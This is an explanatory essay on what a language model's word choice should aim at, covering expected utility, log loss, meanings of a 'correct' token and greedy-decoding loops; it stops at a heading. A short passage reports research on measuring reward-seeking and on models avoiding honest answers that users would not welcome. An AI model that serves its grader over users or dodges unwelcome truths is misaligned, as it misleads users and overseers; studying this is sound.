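# What a language model's choice of words should aim at: outcomes, utilities and how to assess them

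## Choosing a word as a decision under uncertainty

A language model is a computer system that assigns a probability to each way a text might continue. It works one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The prefix is all the text before the next token, including whatever the user has typed. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the prefix is "so long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33 and "your" 0.15. The next-token distribution is the full set of these probabilities, one for every token in the model's vocabulary.

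A decoding rule uses the model's probabilities to choose a single token. Greedy choice always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature brings sampling closer to greedy choice when it is low and closer to a uniform draw when it is high. The chosen token joins the prefix, and the model computes a new distribution from the longer text. Once "all" has been added, for instance, the most probable next token is "the", at 0.77. A long reply repeats this step hundreds of times. *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs* (Trauger and Tewari, 2025) points out that prediction supplies only the probabilities, while a task such as translation needs an actual sequence of tokens. Which decoding rule to use depends on what the text is for.

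### Options, outcomes and utilities

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* sets out the standard version. The chooser has several options. Each option leads to one of several outcomes, states of affairs that matter to how good the choice was, and which outcome follows depends on facts outside the chooser's control. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is. The expected utility of an option *a* is the average utility of its outcomes *o*, weighted by their probabilities:

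EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*), summed over all outcomes *o*

The best option is the one with the highest expected utility. In the encyclopedia's example, a walker is deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Being dry but encumbered has utility 5, being wet 0, and being dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella gives 5 in any weather, while leaving it gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities were instead 4, 2 and 8, their order would be the same, but taking the umbrella would give 4 and leaving it 4.4, so the walker should leave it. The decision therefore depends on the spacing between utilities as well as their order. Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, never changes which option is best, so a single utility means nothing in isolation.

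The theory is normative, meaning that it describes how people ought to choose, and they often choose differently. It does not specify whose values the utilities express. Many theorists interpret utilities as one person's preferences, but the philosopher John Broome interprets them as measures of how objectively good outcomes are. The arithmetic is the same under both interpretations.

### The question for a language model

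ADA511, an online course text on data science and AI, applies this framework to language. Its chapter *Framework* (2025) uses "decision" for activities as well as deliberate choices, because a speaker can at every instant say one word or another, or fall silent. A later chapter, *Example application* (2025), lists some of the considerations behind such choices in human conversation: whether the talk is meant to amuse or to explain something precisely, how likely a word is to offend the listener or a sentence to be misunderstood, and what would happen then. Weizsäcker's *Talking* (2023) calls part of this the "first-order talking belief", meaning the reaction a talker expects from the listener to each possible statement. In the formula above, this belief is P(*o* | *a*), with statements as the options and reactions as the outcomes.

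A next-token distribution gives the probability of each token given the text so far. At least after the first stage of training, these probabilities are not forecasts of how a listener will react. The ADA511 chapter goes further and concludes that language models make no forecast at all of the consequences of their words. That is too strong for current systems, because later stages of training reward whole replies, and how far ahead a trained network looks has to be tested by experiment.

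*The Optimal Predictor Machine generates text* (2025), another chapter of the course, points out that a model computes degrees of belief about the next token but has to output a token, so every step involves a decision. A consistent decision should rest on the utilities of some outcomes, but the chapter calls what those are "still an open question". When the course gives a toy model trained on three-token sequences from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights the obvious utilities, 1 for the correct token and 0 for any other, the output soon runs in a loop. The chapter also questions whether a "correct" token exists. An exercise then breaks the problem into questions about which outcomes are meaningful, whether they depend only on the present token or also on future ones, how to set their utilities, and whether some other view of them might make sense even if it does not reflect natural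 language.

The course text describes earlier approaches as mostly intuition and "playing around". Trauger and Tewari, by contrast, write down goals as loss functions (a loss is a utility with its sign reversed), assume that the model has learned the true distribution of text, and work out which decoding rules are optimal for each goal. No single rule is optimal for both of the goals they study. But both goals compare the generated sequence with the true distribution of text and leave out what happens to the person who reads it, which is what candidate utilities differ on most.

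### A worked example

Suppose a user sends a photo of a mushroom and asks whether it is safe to eat. The next-token distribution gives "Yes" 0.45, "No" 0.35 and "I" 0.20, where "I" opens the reply "I can't tell, ask an expert". Assume for now that the first word fixes the whole reply and that the user acts on it. (In general the value of a word depends on the words that follow.)

Take first the utility that awards 1 for matching the likely text and 0 otherwise. The outcome is whether the choice agrees with the token that would in fact come next in a text of this kind. A utility matrix sets this out, with a row for each option and a column for each possibility:

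| Token chosen | Text has "Yes" (0.45) | Text has "No" (0.35) | Text has "I" (0.20) | Expected utility |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| "Yes" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| "No" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.35 |
| "I" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |

"Yes" has the highest expected utility. The matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so each token's expected utility equals its probability, and the most probable token is always chosen. *Making decisions*, the course's chapter on the expected-utility rule, explains that the ADA511 software assumes this matrix if the user supplies no utilities, which amounts to scoring by accuracy.

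Now suppose the outcomes are what happens to the user. The mushroom is edible with probability 0.9. Eating it safely has utility 1, being poisoned has utility −100, and not eating it has utility 0. Asking an expert reduces utility by 0.1. The expert is always right, so a user who asks eats the mushroom if it is edible and otherwise throws it away.

| Token chosen | Mushroom edible (0.9) | Mushroom poisonous (0.1) | Expected utility |
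|---|---:|---:|---:|
| "Yes" | 1 | −100 | −9.1 |
| "No" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I" | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

For "Yes" the sum is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−100) = −9.1, and for "I" it is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × (−0.1) = 0.8. "I" is now the best choice even though it is the least probable of the three tokens, and "Yes", the most probable, is by far the worst.

If *p* is the probability that the mushroom is edible, "Yes" scores 0.1 − 100 × (1 − *p*) more than "I", so it is the better choice of the two only when *p* exceeds 0.999. The threshold is this high because the utility of poisoning is so low. If the worst case were a mild stomach ache with utility −0.5, "Yes" would score 0.85 and be the best choice, even though the outcomes would be ranked in the same order. A designer who knows only that poisoning is worse than going hungry therefore cannot tell which word is best.

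"Yes" also turns out well nine times in ten, and the user is then slightly better off than with "I", having saved the price of the expert. *Framework* warns against judging a decision by how it happens to turn out. In its example, one person takes a bet with a small possible win and a large possible loss, and wins. Another takes a bet with an equally small possible win and loss, and loses. The second person still made the better decision. A test that counted how often each reply proved best for the user would make the same mistake and favour "Yes".

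The two matrices differ in structure as well as in their numbers. *Utilities* (2025), also from the course, contrasts choosing a mode of transport, where going on foot raises the probability of getting wet, with image classification, where the true label is fixed before the program picks one. In the first matrix, word choice is like classification, because the text already has a next token and the choice cannot change it. In the second, the choice affects the outcome, since the probability of poisoning is 0.1 after "Yes" and zero after "No".

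### A belief about text and a belief about the world

The example contains two probabilities that are easy to confuse. The 0.45 is the probability that "Yes" comes next in a document that begins like this one, while the 0.9 is a belief about a mushroom. *Utilities* states that probabilities and utilities must refer to the same things, so a person who likes oranges and is indifferent to apples should ask how many oranges there are. Likewise, if the utilities concern the user's health, the 0.45 is the wrong probability to use with them because it is about text.

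*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) argues that the probability with which a model says something need not be the probability that it is true. Suppose a coin is biased towards heads. A model that reproduces the frequencies of text will say "heads" too often even for this coin, because writers favour the word. A model that aims at accurate prediction should say "heads" with probability 1. Neither figure is the coin's probability of landing heads. The paper also cites a survey in which about 10% of American adults believed the Earth is flat. A model that sampled its answers from those opinions would say the Earth is flat in roughly one conversation in ten, but this would not mean that the Earth is flat with probability 0.1.

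Training complicates this further. The first stage, pretraining, minimises log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the corpus token (the token that came next in a training text). The model's probabilities therefore approximate frequencies in text. Instruction tuning then fits the model to replies that people selected for being helpful. Training on rewards shifts probability towards whichever reply scores highest, with a penalty for moving too far from the earlier distribution. Wagner and Abend argue that after this training, a high probability for "Yes" shows that the model favours that response but does not measure how likely the response is to be true. They propose that the model state its estimate in words or numbers instead. They concede that these stated probabilities are often unreliable, though less so than the token probabilities. A designer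 who wants to use the second matrix must therefore get both the utilities and a usable 0.9 from somewhere other than the next-token distribution.

### Whose utility?

The −100 in the example is a value judgement that a designer might adopt. Which utility a designer should set is a normative question, and it is the subject here. Whether training makes a model act on that judgement, and whether the model has a utility function of its own, are empirical questions. They matter because they bear on whether the designer's choice would take effect. Writers on language models often conflate the three questions.

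The essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* uses an analogy with evolution to distinguish what a model was trained to do from what it aims at. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but a person doing arithmetic is not thinking about reproduction. Similarly, a network trained to predict tokens need not represent "produce likely text" as a goal. The analogy shows only that we can't safely infer a model's goals from its training objective, and we still have to measure what training did instil.

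Different aims can produce the same behaviour, so measuring what a model is aiming at takes some care. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gives an example from programming. Researchers teach a model that its grader rewards one style of code, and the model starts writing in that style. It may be serving the grader, or it may have inferred that users want that style too. The paper proposes training contrasting beliefs into the model, so that satisfying the grader and serving the user call for different behaviour.

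There is evidence that language models have stable preferences, which bears on whether they have utility functions of their own. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models choose between pairs of tasks and then carry out the chosen one. The models tended to pick the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative, and they strongly avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would not welcome. More capable models had fewer circular preferences. Many of these tendencies have no evident source in the training objectives; for instance, developers often reward models for doing tedious work. If that is right, a model's dispositions can differ from its designer's utility without anyone having intended it.

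Stable choices are not enough to establish a utility function. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, note that it is easy to fit such a function to a fixed set of choices, so they test whether the preferences extend to new cases. They wrote 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of an outcome from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. Against the same alternative, a coherent chooser should never pick a better version less often than a worse one. GPT-5.4 passed in 41.3% of the comparisons without step-by-step reasoning and in 58.6% with it, and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better in both conditions. The test is strict, since one small dip along the ladder counts as failure, but the results still cast doubt on the idea that coherence simply grows with capability. Wang and colleagues measured coherence only by the absence of cycles.

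*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) reports the finding closest to word choice. Zhou and Ackerman fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these utilities predicted further choices with 94% accuracy on average. They then gave the models writing tasks framed as a competition, in which a winning text would bring about an outcome that the model ranked either high or low. Blinded judges preferred the texts written for high-ranked outcomes 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The test could detect a difference, because texts from models that were simply urged to do well won 76.8% of comparisons. Plainly harmful outcomes did lower the quality of the writing, so stated consequences can affect a model's words, but the effect was not proportional to the utilities implied by the same model's choices. A designer therefore cannot assume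 that a model will choose its words more carefully because it ranks a healthy user above a poisoned one.

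## What a "correct" next token could be

The simplest candidate utility is 1 for the correct token and 0 for any other, which assumes that a correct token exists. "Correct" has at least five possible meanings here, and which token is correct often depends on the meaning used.

### Five meanings of "correct"

The correct token could be the corpus token, meaning the one that came next in a training text. It could be the token a particular writer would have chosen, which is what matters when a model finishes someone's email. It could be what a population of writers would choose, in which case the answer is a distribution that gives each token's share. It could also be any token that begins an acceptable continuation, or the token that begins a true answer or the best answer.

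Four prefixes show how much these meanings differ. The first, "She opened the door and saw a", is from a story. The second, "this sticker can be", is from *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens* (Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani, 2026), and either "placed" or "put" would fit. The third is a sum, "17 + 25 =". The fourth is "return", the start of the last line of a Python function that has added up a list in a variable called "total".

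| Meaning of "correct" | Story | Sticker | Sum | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus token | one noun | one of the two verbs | usually 42, but a misprint counts | usually "total", but a bug counts |
| This writer's choice | whatever the writer has planned | the writer's habit | 42, barring a slip | "total", barring a slip |
| A population's choices | spread over many nouns | split between the verbs | nearly all 42 | nearly all "total" |
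| Any acceptable token | hundreds of nouns | both verbs | 42 | "total", or the start of an equivalent expression |
| Start of a true or best answer | no truth to match | both verbs | 42 | "total", or the start of an equivalent expression |

The meanings of "correct" agree on the sum and very nearly on the code, but not on the sticker or the story. Even the sum has a single correct token only if the answer has to be in digits, since "forty-two" is equally true. There is a single correct token when the prefix has already settled both what to say and how to say it, as it has halfway through a word or a verbatim quotation. In the code, the programmer could at first have called the variable "result" or "s", but after writing "total", returning either of the other names would cause an error.

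The corpus token is always unique, but it exists only for text that has already been written. When a user asks a new question, the model has no corpus token to match, and no writer's wording either unless it is finishing somebody else's text. The remaining standards for a model in use are mostly the population's choices, acceptability and truth.

In *Variability Need Not Imply Error*, Ilia and Aziz (2024) estimate the probability that a model gives to adequate responses. They sample ten responses to a prompt, have a judge mark each one as adequate or not, and use the adequate share as the estimate. Two answers to one of their prompts, "What is a date?", can have nothing in common and both be adequate, because a date may be a fruit or a day in the calendar. In tests with OPT, an older family of open models, this share predicted errors better than a measure of how much the sampled answers differed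 in meaning. For one task, predicting the next word after 100 prefixes, Ilia and Aziz had to create the failures artificially by swapping in unrelated prefixes, which probably made the failures easy to detect.

If acceptability is the utility, every acceptable token has the same value. It therefore rules out unacceptable tokens but gives no reason to prefer one acceptable token to another.

### The argument against a single target

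Much of the criticism of next-token training rests on an argument with two premises:

1. The corpus token is one draw from several acceptable tokens.
2. A good target does not count acceptable alternatives as errors.

The corpus token is a poor target because a model can incur a loss even when it has the meaning right. *Beyond Tokens* (Iyer, Somani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a text that has "mother" where a model favours "mom".

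The premise about draws is true of the sticker and the story but false of the sum, so its importance depends on how much of a text is like the first two. In the web text that Zhang and colleagues used, about 24% of tokens were complete nouns, verbs or adjectives, where synonyms are most likely. Much of the rest was function words, punctuation and fragments of longer words.

Whether an equally good alternative is an error depends on the purpose. For an editor restoring a damaged manuscript, it is, because the editor wants the original word. The phrase "counting an alternative as an error" is also ambiguous. It might mean that the model incurs a loss whenever it gives probability to a word that is not in the text, or that the model would do best to give that word no probability at all. Log loss counts alternatives as errors only in the first sense.

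### Why log loss needs no correct token

Suppose that after some prefix the true probability of each token *x* is *p*(*x*), and that a model gives it *q*(*x*). The model's expected log loss is

L(*q*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) ln *q*(*x*), summed over all tokens *x*

A model that reported the true probabilities would have the expected loss L(*p*). The difference between the two is

L(*p*) − L(*q*) = Σ *p*(*x*) ln(*q*(*x*) / *p*(*x*))

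For any positive number *u*, ln *u* is at most *u* − 1, and the two are equal only when *u* = 1. Substituting *q*(*x*) / *p*(*x*) for *u* shows that the sum is at most Σ *q*(*x*) − Σ *p*(*x*), which is 1 − 1 = 0. So L(*q*) is never below L(*p*), and it equals L(*p*) only when the model's probabilities are the true ones. Statisticians call a score with this property a strictly proper scoring rule.

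In the mushroom example, the text continued with "Yes", "No" or "I" with probabilities 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. The lowest possible expected loss is

−(0.45 × ln 0.45 + 0.35 × ln 0.35 + 0.20 × ln 0.20) = 0.359 + 0.367 + 0.322 ≈ 1.05 nats

Log loss is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A model that gave "Yes" a probability of 0.90 and the other two 0.05 each would have an expected loss of 1.70 nats, and one that gave "Yes" a probability of 1 would have an infinite expected loss. Log loss therefore penalises a model heavily for ignoring the alternatives. Each corpus token is evidence about a distribution, just as one voter's answer to a pollster is evidence about the electorate rather than the correct vote.

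Dinh and Vo (2026), in *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, show what can go wrong when a training objective allows only one answer. In the method they study, a network represents a hidden piece of an image or text as a point in a vector space, and training minimises the squared distance between the predicted point and the actual one. The best prediction is then the average of the possible answers. If the missing word could be "hive" or "wasp", the average may lie between the two and represent no word at all. Predicting a distribution avoids this problem because both words can receive probability. Dinh and Vo trained one network on 100,000 images and another on 100,000 sentences. The image network remained stable, but the text network's representations became more and more alike and transferred poorly to other tasks. This pattern recurred with five different samples of sentences. The two networks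 had different designs, so the comparison is imperfect, but the result is consistent with the averaging problem.

The argument doesn't apply to log loss, because its target is a distribution. That distribution reflects how often people choose each token, not how acceptable the token is. If one writer in fifty makes a certain mistake after a prefix, the ideal model gives that mistake a probability of 0.02.

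### Prefixes that occur only once

The proof concerns an average over many continuations of the same prefix. But Ilia and Aziz (2024) point out in *Predict the Next Word* that most prefixes in a training corpus are unique, so training usually provides only one sample from each distribution the model is supposed to learn.

A network gives each token a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. When log loss is the objective, an update raises the score of the corpus token in proportion to 1 minus its probability, and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's probability. If the model gives "Yes", "No" and "I" their true probabilities of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, and the text has "No", the scores change in the ratio −0.45, +0.65 and −0.20, so the score of "I" falls even though it was also a good way to begin.

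Rahman and Pokharel (2026), in *Rethinking Structured Generation*, prove the corresponding result for whole outputs such as database queries and charts, which often have several correct forms. Training on one reference answer lowers the score of every other valid answer. They propose a loss that depends on the total probability of all valid answers. With this loss, if "No" and "I" both count as valid because neither leads to a poisoning, the changes become −0.45, +0.29 and +0.16. Someone must identify the valid answers, which is practical for database queries because a computer can run two queries and compare the results. Rahman and Pokharel say the method does not apply directly to free text that lacks a reliable test of equivalence.

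But the score of "I" can fall in one update without falling in the long run. When the network's probabilities match the true ones, the score falls by 0.20 in 80% of cases and rises by 0.80 in the other 20%, so the changes average to zero. If a prefix occurs only once, the cancellation has to come from similar prefixes. This can happen because the network uses the same parameters for all of them, so what it learns from one sentence about a person afraid of bees affects its predictions for the next. A network that memorised its corpus would give each corpus token a probability close to 1. How well real networks generalise is an empirical question.

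### What people write next

One can ask many people for the next word after the same prefix and compare their answers with a model's probabilities. The Provo Corpus contains such answers for 55 short English passages. Cutting the passages after each word gives 2,687 prefixes, and an average of about 40 people supplied a next word for each.

Ilia and Aziz compared these answers with words sampled from three models, using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 when the sets are identical and 1 when they have no words in common. Two halves of the human group differed by 0.42 on average, partly because small groups rarely give the same words in the same proportions, so we could hardly expect a model to do better. GPT-2 differed from people by 0.64, the much larger BLOOM by 0.61, and the ChatGPT of the time by 0.76.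 GPT-2 matched people well when the prefix left little choice, as in completing a prepositional verb, and least well when many words were possible.

Ilia and Aziz also scored the same predictions against the corpus word alone, using a standard calibration error, which measures whether a predictor is right as often as its probabilities imply. GPT-2's error was 0.02 and the human participants' was 0.14, so GPT-2 appeared far better calibrated than people. They conclude that the measure is unreliable for this task. The two findings are compatible, though, because GPT-2's top predictions can be right about as often as its probabilities imply over all prefixes, even when the spread of its probabilities after a particular prefix is wrong.

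In a follow-up, *Learning to vary*, Groot, Lacunes and Ilia (2025) tested whether the single corpus word was the cause. They trained models further on most of the Provo passages and measured how far the models' predictions were from human answers on the rest.

| Further training | GPT-2 | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.607 | 0.812 |
| Corpus word only | 0.612 | 0.805 |
| Most common human answer only | 0.556 | 0.563 |
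| All human answers | 0.550 | 0.499 |
| Two halves of the human group | 0.443 | 0.443 |

More training on corpus words made almost no difference, while training on all the human answers brought Mistral most of the way to the human level. This supports the complaint about single draws, but less strongly than it first appears, because most of Mistral's improvement, from 0.812 to 0.563, also occurred when each prefix's only target was the most common human answer. Having many targets accounted for the last 0.064. After the training, Mistral also gave the right answer less often on a small set of factual questions that each had only one.

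A more recent paper, *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026), compares Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters against a larger set of human answers, covering 3,085 sentence openings with at least 100 responses each. Larger models matched people better. For "He hated bees and feared encountering a", the most common human answers were "hive", "swarm", "bee", "nest" and "wasp". The 2.8-billion-parameter model's top five were "swarm", "bee", "colony" and what look like the first parts of "hive" and "wasp". But the correlation between its probabilities and the human ones was only 0.49, and it gave a probability of about 0.25 to words that three-quarters of people gave. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) reports that agreement is weaker for improbable words, possibly in part because there are too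 few human answers to estimate small probabilities.

All these models are small or old by late-2026 standards, so the distances are little evidence about current systems. The trend with size suggests that models do generalise across prefixes, though imperfectly. Participants' guesses are also a questionable yardstick, because participants guess how somebody else's sentence continues, whereas an author has something to say. A model could have learned exactly what authors write and still differ from what participants guess.

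### Text, answers and events

*What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) offers a way to sort out such cases by distinguishing three distributions that a model might aim at. The completion distribution describes how texts continue, the response distribution describes what to say to give the best answer, and the event distribution describes how likely things are to happen in the world.

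Suppose the biased coin lands heads 60% of the time. The event distribution gives heads a probability of 0.6, the completion distribution probably gives it more, and the response distribution gives it 1. Someone who always guesses heads is right 60% of the time, while someone who guesses heads at random 60% of the time is right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52).

The prefix can change which of these figures is appropriate. "Heads" should follow with probability 0.6 if the prefix describes a witness who saw the coin land and always reports faithfully, but with probability 1 if it describes someone who knows the bias and has to guess. Similarly, after "The keys to the cabinet", a model of text should give "are" a probability equal to how often writers use it there. But if a user quotes those words and asks which word is most likely to come next, "are" should have a probability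 close to 1, provided it is the most frequent continuation. Wagner and Abend therefore reject the assumption, which they find in earlier research, that a good model would give the same probabilities in both cases.

On this account, a model should aim to match the population's choices when it continues a story and to give the best answer when it responds to a question. ChatGPT's developers trained it to give good responses, which may have narrowed its range of words, so its distance of 0.76 doesn't necessarily mean that it failed to learn how people write.

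Wagner and Abend admit that their three categories are coarse and that language has no fixed underlying distribution. They also assume that a single response is best when they recommend putting all the probability on one response. If "placed" and "put" are equally good, any division of the probability between them is optimal.

### Rewarding an exact match

Reinforcement pre-training again uses a single target. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) had a model reason in writing before predicting the next token, then gave it a reward of 1 if the prediction exactly matched the corpus text and 0 otherwise. The training reward is therefore the ones-and-zeros utility matrix from the mushroom example.

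Its effect is quite different from that of log loss. If the next token is "Yes", "No" or "I" with probabilities 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, a model that always predicts "Yes" has an expected reward of 0.45. One that samples from the true distribution has an expected reward of 0.45² + 0.35² + 0.20² = 0.365. The two objectives rank the same models in almost opposite orders:

| Model's probabilities for "Yes", "No", "I" | Expected log loss (lower is better) | Expected reward for an exact match, when sampling |
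|---|---:|---:|
| 0.45, 0.35, 0.20 (the true ones) | 1.05 | 0.365 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10 | 0.333 |
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 1.70 | 0.433 |
| 1, 0, 0 | infinite | 0.450 |

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, explain the difference by rewriting log loss as a reward too. They treat each token as a one-step task. Log loss is then equivalent to a reward of 1 divided by the model's probability for the corpus token, and 0 for any other token. If the model gives "I" a probability of 0.20, choosing "I" brings a reward of 5 when the text has "I". If it gives "Yes" a probability of 0.45, choosing "Yes" brings about 2.2 when the text has "Yes". The larger reward for rare tokens offsets their rarity. When the model's probabilities are the true ones, the average reward is 1 for every choice (0.20 × 5 for "I" and 0.45 × 2.2 for "Yes"), so training does not push the model towards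 any of them. With a flat reward of 1, "Yes" has the highest average reward whatever the model's probabilities are, so training keeps pushing the model towards it.

An exact-match reward has practical advantages. A simple rule computes it from any text, and a model has fewer ways to exploit a rule than to exploit a network that judges quality. Dong and colleagues used this reward to train a 14-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics problems and their solutions, leaving out tokens that a small model found easy to predict. On the hardest tokens in new problems, accuracy rose from 20.4% to 23.8%, and the model also improved on two general benchmarks. But more than three-quarters of its predictions on those tokens still did not match the text, and some of these may have been good continuations. In one sample of its reasoning, the model lists "examples", "steps" and "methods" as ways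 to continue "we can go over some", and at most one of these can earn a reward even though all three are reasonable.

A later method, *RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025), keeps the written reasoning but returns to log loss. It rewards a piece of reasoning by how much it raises the log-probability of the corpus token compared with a version of the model that did not reason. The paper proves that the expected reward equals the reduction in expected log loss. If the model starts with equal probabilities for "Yes", "No" and "I", reasoning that leads it to the true probabilities gets an average reward of 1.10 − 1.05 = 0.05 nats, while reasoning that leads it to 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 gets an average of −0.60. The overconfident reasoning would have scored higher with an exact-match reward.

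RLP raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's average score on mathematics and science benchmarks from 30.3 to 36.0, while ordinary training on the same text raised it only to 30.9. Hatamizadeh and colleagues also report that RLP did slightly better than exact-match rewards. Because these benchmarks have definite answers, they cannot show which method better preserves alternative continuations in open-ended text.

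For tasks of this kind, a narrow distribution may even help. Wu and colleagues pretrained models of up to 20 billion parameters with modified rewards. Models given larger rewards for the corpus token had narrower distributions, predicted about as accurately, and gained more from later reinforcement learning on mathematics. This contradicts the common intuition that a broader distribution helps a model explore.

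### Giving credit for synonyms

Some researchers keep log loss but count more than one next token as correct. The survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (Wyatt, Joshi and Salim, 2025) describes the motive as a mismatch between the ideas people reason with and the word fragments models predict. Two groups have tried to reduce this mismatch by giving credit for any token from a set of words with the same meaning.

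Zhang and colleagues build the sets from the model's own predictions. For each noun, verb or adjective that is a single token, they take the model's 100 most probable tokens and keep up to ten that could replace the original word. They select these using either a measure of similarity between the words' representations or another model. The loss is minus the logarithm of the set's total probability. If a set contains only "placed", with probability 0.4, and "put", with 0.1, the loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.69. It would be the same if each had 0.25, because the loss doesn't depend on how the model divides the probability within the set.

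Iyer and colleagues instead average the logarithms of the individual probabilities. That gives a loss of 1.61 for probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1 but 1.39 for 0.25 and 0.25, so for a given total, the loss is lowest when the probability is divided equally. Minimising it would make "mommy" as probable as "mother" in a legal document if both were in the set. The method also depends on how good the sets are. Iyer and colleagues give "pie" and "cookie" as synonyms of "cake", but replacing "cake" with either would change the meaning of a sentence about a birthday party.

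Iyer and colleagues got mixed results. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 8,000 sentences for each variant and then adapted it to seven classification tasks. Their figures do not support their claim that the concept-trained models consistently beat ordinary ones. On SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, several models trained with the new loss scored about 0.35, close to chance. All eight models with ordinary further training scored above 0.75.

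Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence. They trained nine models from three families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They compared these with models that had ordinary training on the same text, random word sets in place of synonyms, or extra sentences with synonyms swapped in. The concept-trained models agreed better with human judgements of how similar two sentences are, and did better on questions about factual knowledge but not on questions about common sense. They predicted nouns, verbs and adjectives more accurately than models with ordinary further training, but their overall perplexity (the exponential of the average log loss) was one to two points worse. Giving those words extra weight in the ordinary log loss improved their prediction even more, but did less for agreement with human judgements of similarity. The benefit therefore seems to come from the synonyms, not just from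 the emphasis on important words.

These experiments used passages of at most 256 tokens and covered only words that form a single token. Zhang and colleagues tested how their models represent sentences and answer multiple-choice questions, but did not have them write freely, so it is unknown whether the models choose better words. Synonym sets also don't cover choices about what happens in a story, because a fox and a policeman at the door are both acceptable but mean quite different things.

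## Choosing the most probable word, and where it fails

If the correct next token has utility 1 and every other token has utility 0, a token's expected utility equals its probability, as in the first matrix of the mushroom example. Greedy choice is therefore optimal for a single step taken alone, but a reply takes hundreds of steps.

### A model that repeats one clause

*The Optimal Predictor Machine generates text* trains a toy model on the 1,904 three-token sequences in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which contain 506 different tokens. The model uses the last two tokens to calculate probabilities for the next one. The text starts with the prompt "ARTICLE x", where "x" replaces a number, and the program always picks the most probable next token. The output begins with everyone's right to freedom of opinion and expression, which is said to include freedom to change one's religion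 or belief, "and the right to freedom of opinion". That last phrase leads back to the start of the clause, and the same 21 tokens repeat until the program stops.

The Declaration contains no such clause. The model has joined Article 19, on opinion, to Article 18, on religion. Both contain the words "this right includes freedom to", and after those words a model that uses only the last two tokens makes the same prediction in either article.

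Greedy choice was bound to loop eventually. The last two tokens determine the next token, and so they also determine the next pair. There are 506 × 506 = 256,036 possible pairs, so if the text goes on long enough, some pair must occur a second time, and everything after it then repeats. In the experiment, that pair was "the right". The same proof applies to any deterministic rule with a fixed, finite memory, whatever utilities it uses, unless the rule ends the text first. The proof does not show that the loop will be short. The course avoids the loop by drawing tokens at random, which needs its own justification.

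### Loops in models with long contexts

Current language models condition on the whole prefix, which grows by one token at every step, so the same prefix never occurs twice and the proof doesn't apply. A model does have a maximum context length, and one that kept running on a sliding window would have to cycle eventually. But with 100,000 possible tokens and a window of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500,000 possible windows, so the proof puts no useful limit on how long the model could run before cycling.

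In *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026), Vera Zúñiga tested the effect of memory length by letting six real language models see only their last few tokens. With two tokens, between 22% and 70% of greedy runs from random starting pairs ended in a single token repeating itself. With 16 tokens, this never happened in four of the models, and it happened in at most 10% of runs in a fifth model. The experiment counted only single repeating tokens, so longer cycles may still have occurred.

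In a larger comparison, *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) found that one self-repeating token dominated in eight of 17 models, again with a two-token memory, so memory is not the only factor. Two of the model families, Pythia and GPT-Neo, were trained on the same text. The line break was the most common destination for all four Pythia models and the two larger GPT-Neo models, but only the Pythia models kept repeating it, so repetitive training text cannot be the whole explanation either.

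Models that use the whole prefix get stuck in loops for another reason. Repetition makes further repetition more probable. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, gave eleven open models text that repeated the same passage up to 200 times. By the end, ten of the models had median odds above 600 to 1 that the next token would continue the repetition.

Greedy choice stays in a loop as long as the loop's next token is the most probable one at every position, even if the probabilities are 0.51 for staying and 0.49 for leaving. Sampling from all tokens always has some chance of leaving. If each repetition has a 0.9 probability of leading to another, the chance of 50 more in a row is 0.9^50, or about 0.005. But a common form of sampling first discards the least probable tokens, keeping just enough to make up, say, 90% of the probability. Once the loop's next token reaches a probability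 of 0.9 at every position, it is the only token kept, so this form of sampling can't leave the loop either.

*Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (Wang, Zou and Min, 2025) describes a system that used a language model with greedy choice to explain the code of financial software. In 75–80% of batch runs, the model at some point repeated a method name, a rule or the closing line of a diagram until it reached the length limit. Processing times rose from 28 minutes to between 40 and 160 minutes. The loops disappeared when the system switched to beam search, which keeps several partial texts and ranks them by total probability, and stopped the search as soon as it had enough complete texts. Without the early stop, 60% of runs still had loops.

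### Why reasoning models loop

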